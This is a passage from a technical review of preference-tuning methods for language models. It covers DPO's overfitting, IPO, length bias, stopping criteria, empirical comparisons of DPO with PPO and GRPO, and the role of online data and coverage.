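The SFT term's weight, α, is hard to set because the balance between the SFT term and the DPO loss changes during training. DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of β times the pair's weight. With β = 0.1, that is 0.05 at the start and 0.005 once the margin reaches 3. If α is 1 and the SFT term is averaged over 250 tokens, its strength is always 1/250, or 0.004. That is less than a tenth of the DPO push at the start, but almost equal to it at a margin of 3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that the SFT term can come to dominate in this way and increase the risk of overfitting. Without the averaging, the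 SFT term's strength would be 1, which exceeds the DPO push from the first step.

The term also does not help in every case. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example of over-optimization in which DPO fails with or without the term.

### When a lower probability is harmless

If SFT has already made the chosen responses about as likely as possible, almost any later change to the policy makes them less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, express this as an approximation. When the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model,

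average of log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average on the left cannot rise above zero, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. A policy that stayed identical to the reference model would keep the chosen responses as likely as they were, but it would learn nothing from the preferences.

In their experiments, quality at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined. *AIPO* (2024) likewise reports better performance from a DPO variant even though both responses in each pair became less likely. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found that a high likelihood goes with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one tends to make outputs more varied and helps on unfamiliar prompts.

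A modest fall in the probability of the preferred responses is harmless when the responses that gain probability are also good. This is more likely in open-ended chat, where a question has many good answers, than in mathematics or refusals, where a small change can make a right answer wrong. The most direct way to check is to read new responses from the policy.

### Labels that always agree

Overfitting can also come from the labels. When every judgment of a pair favors the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, so β no longer determines the final policy.

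Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a small sample of judges can give unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time.

With one-sided labels, β affects only the speed of the drift. A high β helps in a short run, but a long run still pushes the rejected response towards zero probability.

RLHF has some protection because its reward model usually underfits. In theory, fitting one-sided labels requires infinite rewards in RLHF too, but a regularized reward model gives finite ones, so the KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference model.

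Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO as a remedy. Its squared loss gives the growth in the log-probability gap a finite target of 1/(2β). Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and everyone prefers the first. DPO eventually gives the first response 100%, whatever the value of β. IPO gives it 99% with β = 0.1, 62% with β = 1 and 51% with β = 10, so β again controls the distance from the reference model.

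They confirmed this on problems with three possible responses, training for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO put all the probability on a response that won every comparison and almost none on a response that never won. Losing nearly all probability is the more common risk in real data, because most rejected responses appear only once and so never win a comparison.

These toy problems had no prompts or language model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later tested IPO on summarization and found that it stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimized less than DPO did. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

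IPO still controls only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. In the worked example with β = 0.1, IPO's target is for this gap to grow by 5. It grows by exactly 5 whether the log-probabilities end at −49 and −52 or at −55 and −58, so the IPO loss is zero in both cases and does not prevent likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO limits how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities moves, but not how far the policy moves from the reference model.

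A fixed target for the gap's growth can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the IPO loss can reach zero while the policy still favors the rejected response. For example, if the reference model's gap is −6 and the target growth is 5, the loss reaches zero when the gap is −1.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimization usually means that the policy exploits errors in a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimized policies against that second model. As optimization continued, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell.

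DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 prompts.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. A smaller experiment with DPO and SLiC on HH-RLHF, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, showed a similar pattern.

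The researchers fitted the results with a formula from Gao and colleagues:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

Here a and b are fitted constants. For small d, the first term dominates and quality rises. As d grows, log d increases and quality eventually falls. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than they are for this formula.

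The decline often began well before the end of the first epoch. According to the main text, runs that allowed a large KL divergence did best after 25% of the data, but an appendix caption links the early decline to a low KL budget. With batches of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150.

The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ was the same as Zephyr's, but Zephyr's chat scores were best after three epochs. The two runs differed in data, model, batch size and evaluation, so it is hard to say why one policy peaked so much earlier. Still, a low learning rate does not guarantee that quality will last as training continues.

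The obvious remedy is to raise β. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that the model then learns less from the preferences. It proposes χPO, which penalizes drift more strongly and, in theory, uses a smaller β to better balance learning from the preferences against overfitting.

### Longer answers

Length is the easiest symptom of over-optimization to measure. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The difference is only 5%, yet policies trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. The same happened with Reddit summaries, and lower values of β led to longer answers.

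The dataset's small length bias does not explain this by itself. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policies generated. DPO apparently learned a preference for length that shows up mainly outside the training data. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, smaller models relied on length more than larger ones.

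Length growth may also partly explain why DPO quickly reached its best win rate in the original dialogue experiment and then stayed there. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* repeated the experiment with β = 0.1. Within the first 10% of an epoch, the answers had become almost twice as long as the SFT model's and the win rate had peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept growing, but the win rate did not. The researchers suspect that the policy quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn subtler differences in quality. If so, the apparent stability in the original experiment partly reflects that bias.

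Their remedy adds a length term to the margin:

−log σ(margin + c · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

With c = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the margin. This attributes part of the preference to length, so the pair's initial weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

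With the penalty, the win rate on HH-RLHF improved steadily over two epochs and finished higher than under standard DPO. Answers were almost half as long, and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large. However, the user has to tune c, and the experiments on Reddit summaries used values up to 50 times those for HH-RLHF.

Length normalization also shortens answers, without adding such a setting. A third approach, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reduces how much a response's extra length affects its likelihood. It shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

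Controlling length does not always prevent over-optimization. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than before. The policy can evidently overfit to features other than length.

### Stopping without a reliable loss curve

Early stopping can limit all of these failures, because each grows as training continues, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was strongly related to DPO's win rate. With IPO, accuracy seemed to predict win rate slightly, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

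Stopping when the held-out loss rose would have ended Zephyr's run too soon, and waiting for the training loss to level off would have let many of the summarization runs continue too long.

Shi and colleagues propose two other warning signs, based on the policy's k most likely tokens at each step. One is falling entropy among these tokens, which means the policy increasingly favors a few of them. The other is a fall in their combined probability, which means more probability is going to unlikely tokens. Both signs indicated declining performance under several forms of regularization. They take little compute, but they do not measure whether an answer is good.

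The safest method is still to compare answers from several checkpoints, with some control for answer length. The first checkpoint should come early, because quality peaked within 10% of an epoch on HH-RLHF and within 25% on the Reddit summaries.

DPO is stable mainly as an optimization problem. Its loss can fall smoothly, with no reinforcement learning and no value model that can lag behind the policy, but a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of answer quality. PPO's reward can also be misleading, since reward hacking raises it while quality falls. But PPO generates new responses throughout training, so users can see response length or KL divergence growing. Offline DPO generates none, so the same problems can go unnoticed until someone samples from the model.

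## Which trains the better model when both are tuned?

DPO slightly outperformed PPO in the original summarization experiment, but in most controlled comparisons since 2024, PPO or another online method has trained the better model. The lead over DPO ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the task and on how the researchers judged the answers.

No study has tuned offline DPO and RLHF with equal effort. Spangher and colleagues came closest, but they used an online version of DPO.

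### HH-RLHF with a carefully built PPO

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with both PPO and DPO. For PPO, they used the normalization, large batches and moving reference model that greatly improved its results on code, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For DPO, they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 and two epochs, and reported the best result from several batch sizes.

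An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored the answers. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718, so PPO improved on the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did.

GPT-4's verdicts were closer. It compared answers to 100 test prompts and saw each pair in both orders. Conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

| Comparison | Judge | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
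|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the dataset's chosen responses | GPT-4 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| PPO against the dataset's chosen responses | GPT-4 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |

PPO did only two points better than DPO against the chosen responses. It led by 12 points when the two were compared directly, but the standard error of that lead is about 8 points with 100 prompts. People also preferred PPO, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the pairs.

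The same team also compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In the main results, DPO gave safe answers 95.8% of the time and PPO 99.5%. On a helpfulness scale where 0 is the model released with the dataset, DPO scored −2.86 and PPO 1.69. But the data for this DPO run had been filtered to remove pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. With the same filtering, PPO did worse than DPO on both measures, giving safe answers 94.9% of the time and scoring −8.04 for helpfulness, and it often refused to answer.

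### Code, where tests supply the reward

Xu and colleagues found larger differences on programming problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. The researchers used the tests in the problem description to choose ten of these, then ran the ten on hidden tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2% and the DPO model none.

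DPO's 0% comes from a failed run in which the model was writing meaningless fragments of code after one epoch, so it doesn't show how well a tuned DPO could do. A run with a much lower learning rate or an earlier stop could have stayed near the SFT model's 15.2%, so 7 points is a fairer estimate of PPO's lead. The training data also differed, since DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO used programs the model wrote itself, with rewards from the tests.

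On APPS, DPO trained on programs written by the starting model, five per problem, and labeled correct or incorrect by running tests. If all five failed, a correct program from the dataset served as the chosen response. The table shows the share of introductory problems each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama size | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
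| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

DPO never beat the SFT model, even with nearly perfect labels. PPO beat the SFT model only at the two larger model sizes. At 34 billion parameters, PPO raised the pass rate on interview-level problems from 10.1% to 18.0%, while DPO lowered it to 9.3%.

### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues started both DPO and PPO from Tülu 2 13B and used the same preference pairs for each. For PPO, they trained the reward model on those pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to save computation. The scores are averages over the six skills in their earlier comparison of datasets, and the SFT model's average was 56.8.

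| Preference pairs | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Some of these leads are too small to trust. The same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main results and 61.7 in an appendix, and the lower score cuts its lead over DPO from 1.2 points to 0.7.

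The average also hides larger differences between skills.

| Skill | PPO's average lead | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
| Coding | 2.9 | 0.5 to 6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to 2.2 |
| Safety | 2.3 | −0.7 to 12.1 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 | −1.1 to 1.6 |

Coding is the only skill in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, but PPO less so. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on safety. Most of PPO's lead in reasoning and most of its loss in truthfulness come from Nectar, a synthetic dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps on math problems, which may explain the reasoning gains.

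On AlpacaEval 2, one of the instruction-following tests, PPO led by 3.4 points on average. In PPO runs on UltraFeedback, the lowest β gave the best AlpacaEval 2 scores but reduced accuracy on GSM8K. The difference is probably because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2 and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model.

DPO ran with Zephyr's settings, while PPO was tuned more, including a search over β for each size of reward model. PPO can also use resources that offline DPO cannot. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO's average score rose to 62.8, mainly because GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When the team also replaced the UltraFeedback prompts with the GSM8K training questions, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. DPO would have needed a preference pair for each of those questions, but PPO could use them without preference labels.

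PPO produced a better model than DPO but took about nine times as long. The faster PPO setup, which used larger batches of responses, averaged only 0.1 points more than DPO. Sampling four responses per prompt raised its score to 61.4 but increased the time from 12 hours to 32. On UltraFeedback, PPO was clearly better only in its slowest form or with a larger reward model.

### Why the HH-RLHF results disagree

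On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues found a clear win for PPO, while Ivison and colleagues found a tie. The most obvious reason is that Xu's team scored replies to the same kind of dialogue the models had trained on. Ivison's team averaged results across tests that included factual knowledge and coding, which a dialogue dataset can hardly improve. Even in Xu's study, PPO's advantage was large by one measure and only two points by another.

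The choice of judge may also favor PPO. PPO optimizes the score from one reward model, and a second reward model used as the judge may share some of the first one's biases, even if it wasn't used in training. GPT-4 and human judges avoid this problem, but GPT-4 is biased towards long answers, and the GPT-4 comparisons on HH-RLHF did not correct for length.

The starting models differed as well. Tülu 2 13B was already a strong general assistant, and HH-RLHF raised its average by only about one point with either method, so the two results couldn't differ much. Llama 2 7B had more room to improve. The choice of starting model can also easily handicap DPO, because the same SFT model usually serves as its reference. In slides for a conference talk, Xu and colleagues recommend another round of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues had done for their dialogue experiment.

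Tuning effort probably explains less of PPO's advantage over DPO than it seems to. The PPO that beat DPO used batches of 512 and five epochs, while the one that tied with DPO used batches of 64 and one epoch. But on HH-RLHF, even the basic PPO with batches of 64 reached a reward of 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. DPO's reward also barely changed between β = 0.05 and β = 0.2, although a search over its learning rate might have helped.

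"Trained on HH-RLHF" can refer to different data. One team used the full dataset, and another used about 60,000 pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) keeps only the single-turn dialogues and uses the same settings for its methods unless it states otherwise. Using the same settings makes an experiment easy to interpret, but it can favor whichever method those settings suit.

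### Newer comparisons on chat

Later studies with stronger reward models found a larger gap on chat. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts, using the same reward model for all three. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after a short SFT stage. For DPO, the starting model generated eight responses to each prompt before training, so DPO was offline but its data were initially on-policy.

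The table averages results over the four starting models, for versions that answer without first writing a reasoning trace. For WildBench, which uses real user requests, a judge compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale from −100 to 100. MATH-500 contains 500 hard math problems.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | −57.9 | −51.4 | −41.8 | −36.8 |
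| IFEval | 57.4 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| MATH-500 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 50.1 |

Both online methods did better than DPO on WildBench but worse on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as avoiding commas. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lower IFEval scores to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer follows such instructions. DPO gained less from this reward model but was also harmed less by this weakness. The results varied by model. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and PPO tied on WildBench at −51.8, while GRPO reached −34.4. The team did not extensively tune the settings, so better-tuned DPO might have narrowed the gap.

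Lanchantin and colleagues found an even larger gap with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate models for chat and mathematics. For chat, the same reward model ranked the stored responses for DPO and scored new ones for GRPO. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 27.3 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
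| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 54.3 |
| MATH-500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.1 |

GRPO led by 22 and 16 points on the two chat tests but by only 4 points on mathematics. These results contradict the common assumption that online training matters mainly for tasks with checkable answers. However, the chat scores come from language-model judges, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The online chat models also produced increasingly long answers during training, which the researchers partly controlled for by selecting checkpoints by length-adjusted reward.

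### Grade-school mathematics at four model sizes

Mathematics avoids the problem of biased judges because each answer is right or wrong. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All methods used the same code, optimizer and learning rate. The prompts were GSM8K training problems. SFT imitated the dataset's solutions, DPO used pairs built from the model's own answers, and online RL evidently rewarded correct answers. The main online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO that clips each token's probability ratio separately.

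| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Online RL (SGRPO) | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online RL beat DPO by 8.9 points. DPO's three seeds ranged from 48.2% to 49.6% and online RL's from 57.5% to 58.6%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. But DPO also lost to plain SFT at this size. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO slightly outperformed online RL. Li suggests that the larger model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes.

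Online RL did not reliably beat DPO, either. After one epoch at 1.5 billion parameters, two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both below DPO. The best online run used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO.

DPO improved the starting model by 8 points at 7 billion parameters, but the study has no online result at that size, so it cannot show whether online RL would still lead. Lanchantin and colleagues found a 4-point gap on MATH-500 with an 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that some of the lead would remain.

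These scores partly measure formatting. The 3-billion-parameter starting model answered 62.9% of problems correctly under lenient grading, but only 10.7% in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO under strict grading but scored 81.0% to DPO's 85.0% under lenient grading. The skills did not transfer to harder problems. On the MATH benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% with online RL and 26.5% with DPO.

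### Seed variance and twenty versions of the loss

Li discovered that a software default had kept the data in the same order for every seed, so nearly all the offline runs that should have differed were identical. After a fix, DPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points over three seeds. At 3 billion parameters, two seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Two runs are too few to estimate the variance well, but the 4.1-point difference is larger than many published gaps between methods.

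A separate experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of preference training, using five seeds and default settings for each. Standard DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model, had the highest average at 53.9%, followed by DPOP at 53.6%. After a correction for testing 19 alternatives, none was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

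This does not prove that the loss is unimportant. An alternative that varied as much between seeds as DPO did would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be significant, so the 4-point leads of ORPO and DPOP could be real. Twelve of the 20 versions also had identical final training losses across all five seeds, which suggests that the software problem still affected them, although their accuracy varied. SimPO ran with β = 0.1, far below the values of 2 and 10 that Fan and colleagues used for it. The experiment does show that users who keep default settings have little reason to expect a large gain from replacing standard DPO.

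### The gap compared with better data

When DPO and PPO train on the same stored preference pairs, the choice of pairs affects the score far more than the choice of method. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, while moving from the worst of the five datasets to the best added 6.3 points with either method. DPO on UltraFeedback scored at least 2.3 points higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets. Starting from DPO on HH-RLHF, switching to PPO raised the score by 0.1 points, while switching the dataset to UltraFeedback raised it by 3.2.

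Even a large PPO lead could disappear when DPO had more training data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one of the helpfulness subsets of HH-RLHF, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602, slightly below DPO's reward on the full dataset. DPO's reward on the subset was 0.544, barely above the SFT model's.

For chat, PPO therefore leads DPO by about one point on a broad set of skills when its reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO. With a strong, separately trained reward model, online methods led by roughly 10 to 20 points on tests in which a judge compares answers, though they did somewhat worse at following exact instructions. A strong reward model is partly better data, because it brings in preferences from outside the dataset, but in those studies it also labeled the pairs for DPO, which still gained less from its judgments.

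On the checkable tasks used in training, online RL mostly led by 3 to 10 points, but the lead disappeared for the smallest Qwen model. The reward on these tasks comes from tests or known answers, so collecting better preferences can't improve it much. Online RL is therefore a more sensible use of extra computing power for code and mathematics than for a chatbot whose preference pairs still contain many errors.

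## How much does DPO lose by never sampling new responses?

Most comparisons of offline DPO with PPO or GRPO change both the loss and the source of the responses. The DPO loss also works on newly generated responses, so researchers can keep the loss the same and measure how much worse DPO does with a fixed dataset. On chat and mathematics, the fixed dataset accounts for most of the gap between offline DPO and PPO or GRPO.

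### Which responses the pairs cover

Training on a preference pair changes the probabilities of many responses besides the two being compared, because they all depend on the same parameters. Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses the policy could come to write. If every stored answer about the drooping basil suggests checking the soil or watering, the pairs contain no evidence about an answer that suggests bleach. If the policy began to recommend bleach during online training, it would soon generate such an answer, and a judge or reward model could give it a low score, but offline DPO has no step that generates and scores new answers.

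Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never writes C. The dataset contains a single pair, in which A beats B. If the policy gives A and B probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. C's probability does not appear in the formula.

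| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Best policy under RLHF | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Another policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

The policy in the last row has a perfect DPO loss, yet it usually gives a response that appears nowhere in the data. RLHF cannot produce this policy because any probability on C would make the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but the reverse is not true.

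The example relies on C having a reference probability of exactly zero, which never happens in a real language model. If C has a small positive probability, the KL penalty is finite, and the result of RLHF also depends on how the reward model scores C. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 49% each and C 2%, the learned rewards of A and B are 0.5 and −0.5, and β = 0.1. If the reward model gives C a score of 0, the best policy writes C only 0.03% of the time. If it mistakenly gives C a score of 1, the best policy writes C 86% of the time.

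*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adds that the example requires labels that always agree, which implies an infinite difference in reward. The example also shows only which policies the loss permits, not which ones training finds.

Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to the responses it generated. The problem therefore does occur in a trained network, though it is much milder than in the three-response example.

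### The coverage theorem

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF. Their condition for DPO is global coverage, which means that, for some number K, no policy can make any response more than K times as likely as the reference model does. Under this condition, if DPO's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference model, the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to K√ε.

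Without global coverage, a small error in DPO's implicit rewards can cause unbounded harm. Suppose the reference model produces only responses A and B, and the implicit rewards of both are 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each response then has only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to a third response, C. This error doesn't change the DPO loss because the margin between A and B stays the same.

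The preference data for RLHF only has to cover policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward is not bounded in this way, so the limit doesn't apply to DPO.

The theorem explains why online training should be safer, but it gives little indication of how much safer. With about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so K must be at least 10⁴⁷⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The constant for RLHF is smaller, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be very large.

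Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy. Nobody labels the new responses, so HyPO needs no judge or reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three seeds. On UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 8.10 to 7.75, while with HyPO it was 8.09.

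New responses can therefore help even without new preferences, because they can be used to measure how far the policy has drifted. But HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below PPO's, so offline DPO loses more than KL control.

A dataset can have good coverage without containing the best response. In a toy experiment, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 numerical features and trained on pairs from 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but DPO still raised its probability because the features let it generalize. When they treated every response as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. A language model can also generalize from stored pairs, but it may not do so in the way the annotators intended.

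### Bringing the data closer to the policy

Xu and colleagues tested how DPO is affected by a mismatch between the model and its preference data, using SafeRLHF, the dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in SafeRLHF. In some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses. In others, they also had the model write new responses, labeled these with a reward model, ran DPO and repeated the process, using the latest policy as the reference model each time.

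| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra SFT stage raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points without changing the preference pairs. Two rounds of new responses then raised it to PPO's level. Part of that second gain may come from the labels, since a reward model's labels replaced the original annotations.

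However, sampling new responses did not make the policy more helpful. Helpfulness fell in the first round and stayed far below PPO's. The rule for labeling the stored pairs favored the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. PPO used the reward model's scores directly, but pairs do not record the size of a preference, so DPO training may have done little to preserve helpfulness once safety decided most comparisons.

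On HH-RLHF, iterated DPO reached a reward of 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. But with GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of DPO had the same 55% win rate against the dataset's chosen responses.

New responses did not rescue DPO on programming problems. On CodeContests, iterated DPO solved 3.2% of the problems, far below the SFT model's 15.2%.

### The same loss with stored and new responses

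Tang and colleagues tested the effects of coverage and timing separately. They trained small policies (770 million parameters) with the IPO loss on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A much larger preference model relabeled all the pairs, and its labels stood in for human judgments. The offline version trained the policy directly on these pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new responses.

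Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best policy won on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Online training did better even though only the offline version had a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths. The online version used one fixed configuration, based on earlier tuning for summaries.

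Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the dataset still contained the same responses, but on three of the four tasks the policy did little better than with the original offline dataset. It came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena.

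Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the advantage of online training. A pair seems to help most when the policy, at that point in training, would write responses like the ones in the pair. The match does not have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

Offline training barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, even though that policy was much better than the SFT model. Training worked much better on datasets in which at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model.

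The gap also appears with a loss that doesn't compare two responses. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. These experiments used simulated preferences and older models, so they are better evidence of what causes the gap than of its size today.

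### How often the responses need refreshing

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the online method of Guo and colleagues works with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The method's language-model judge adds preferences that the original dataset does not contain. If online DPO with such a judge beats offline DPO on human labels, some of the improvement may come from the judge's labels rather than from sampling new responses.

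Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same source of labels for every version of DPO. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so even the offline data were on-policy at first. The table shows their results for different intervals between refreshes of the model that generates responses.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
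|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
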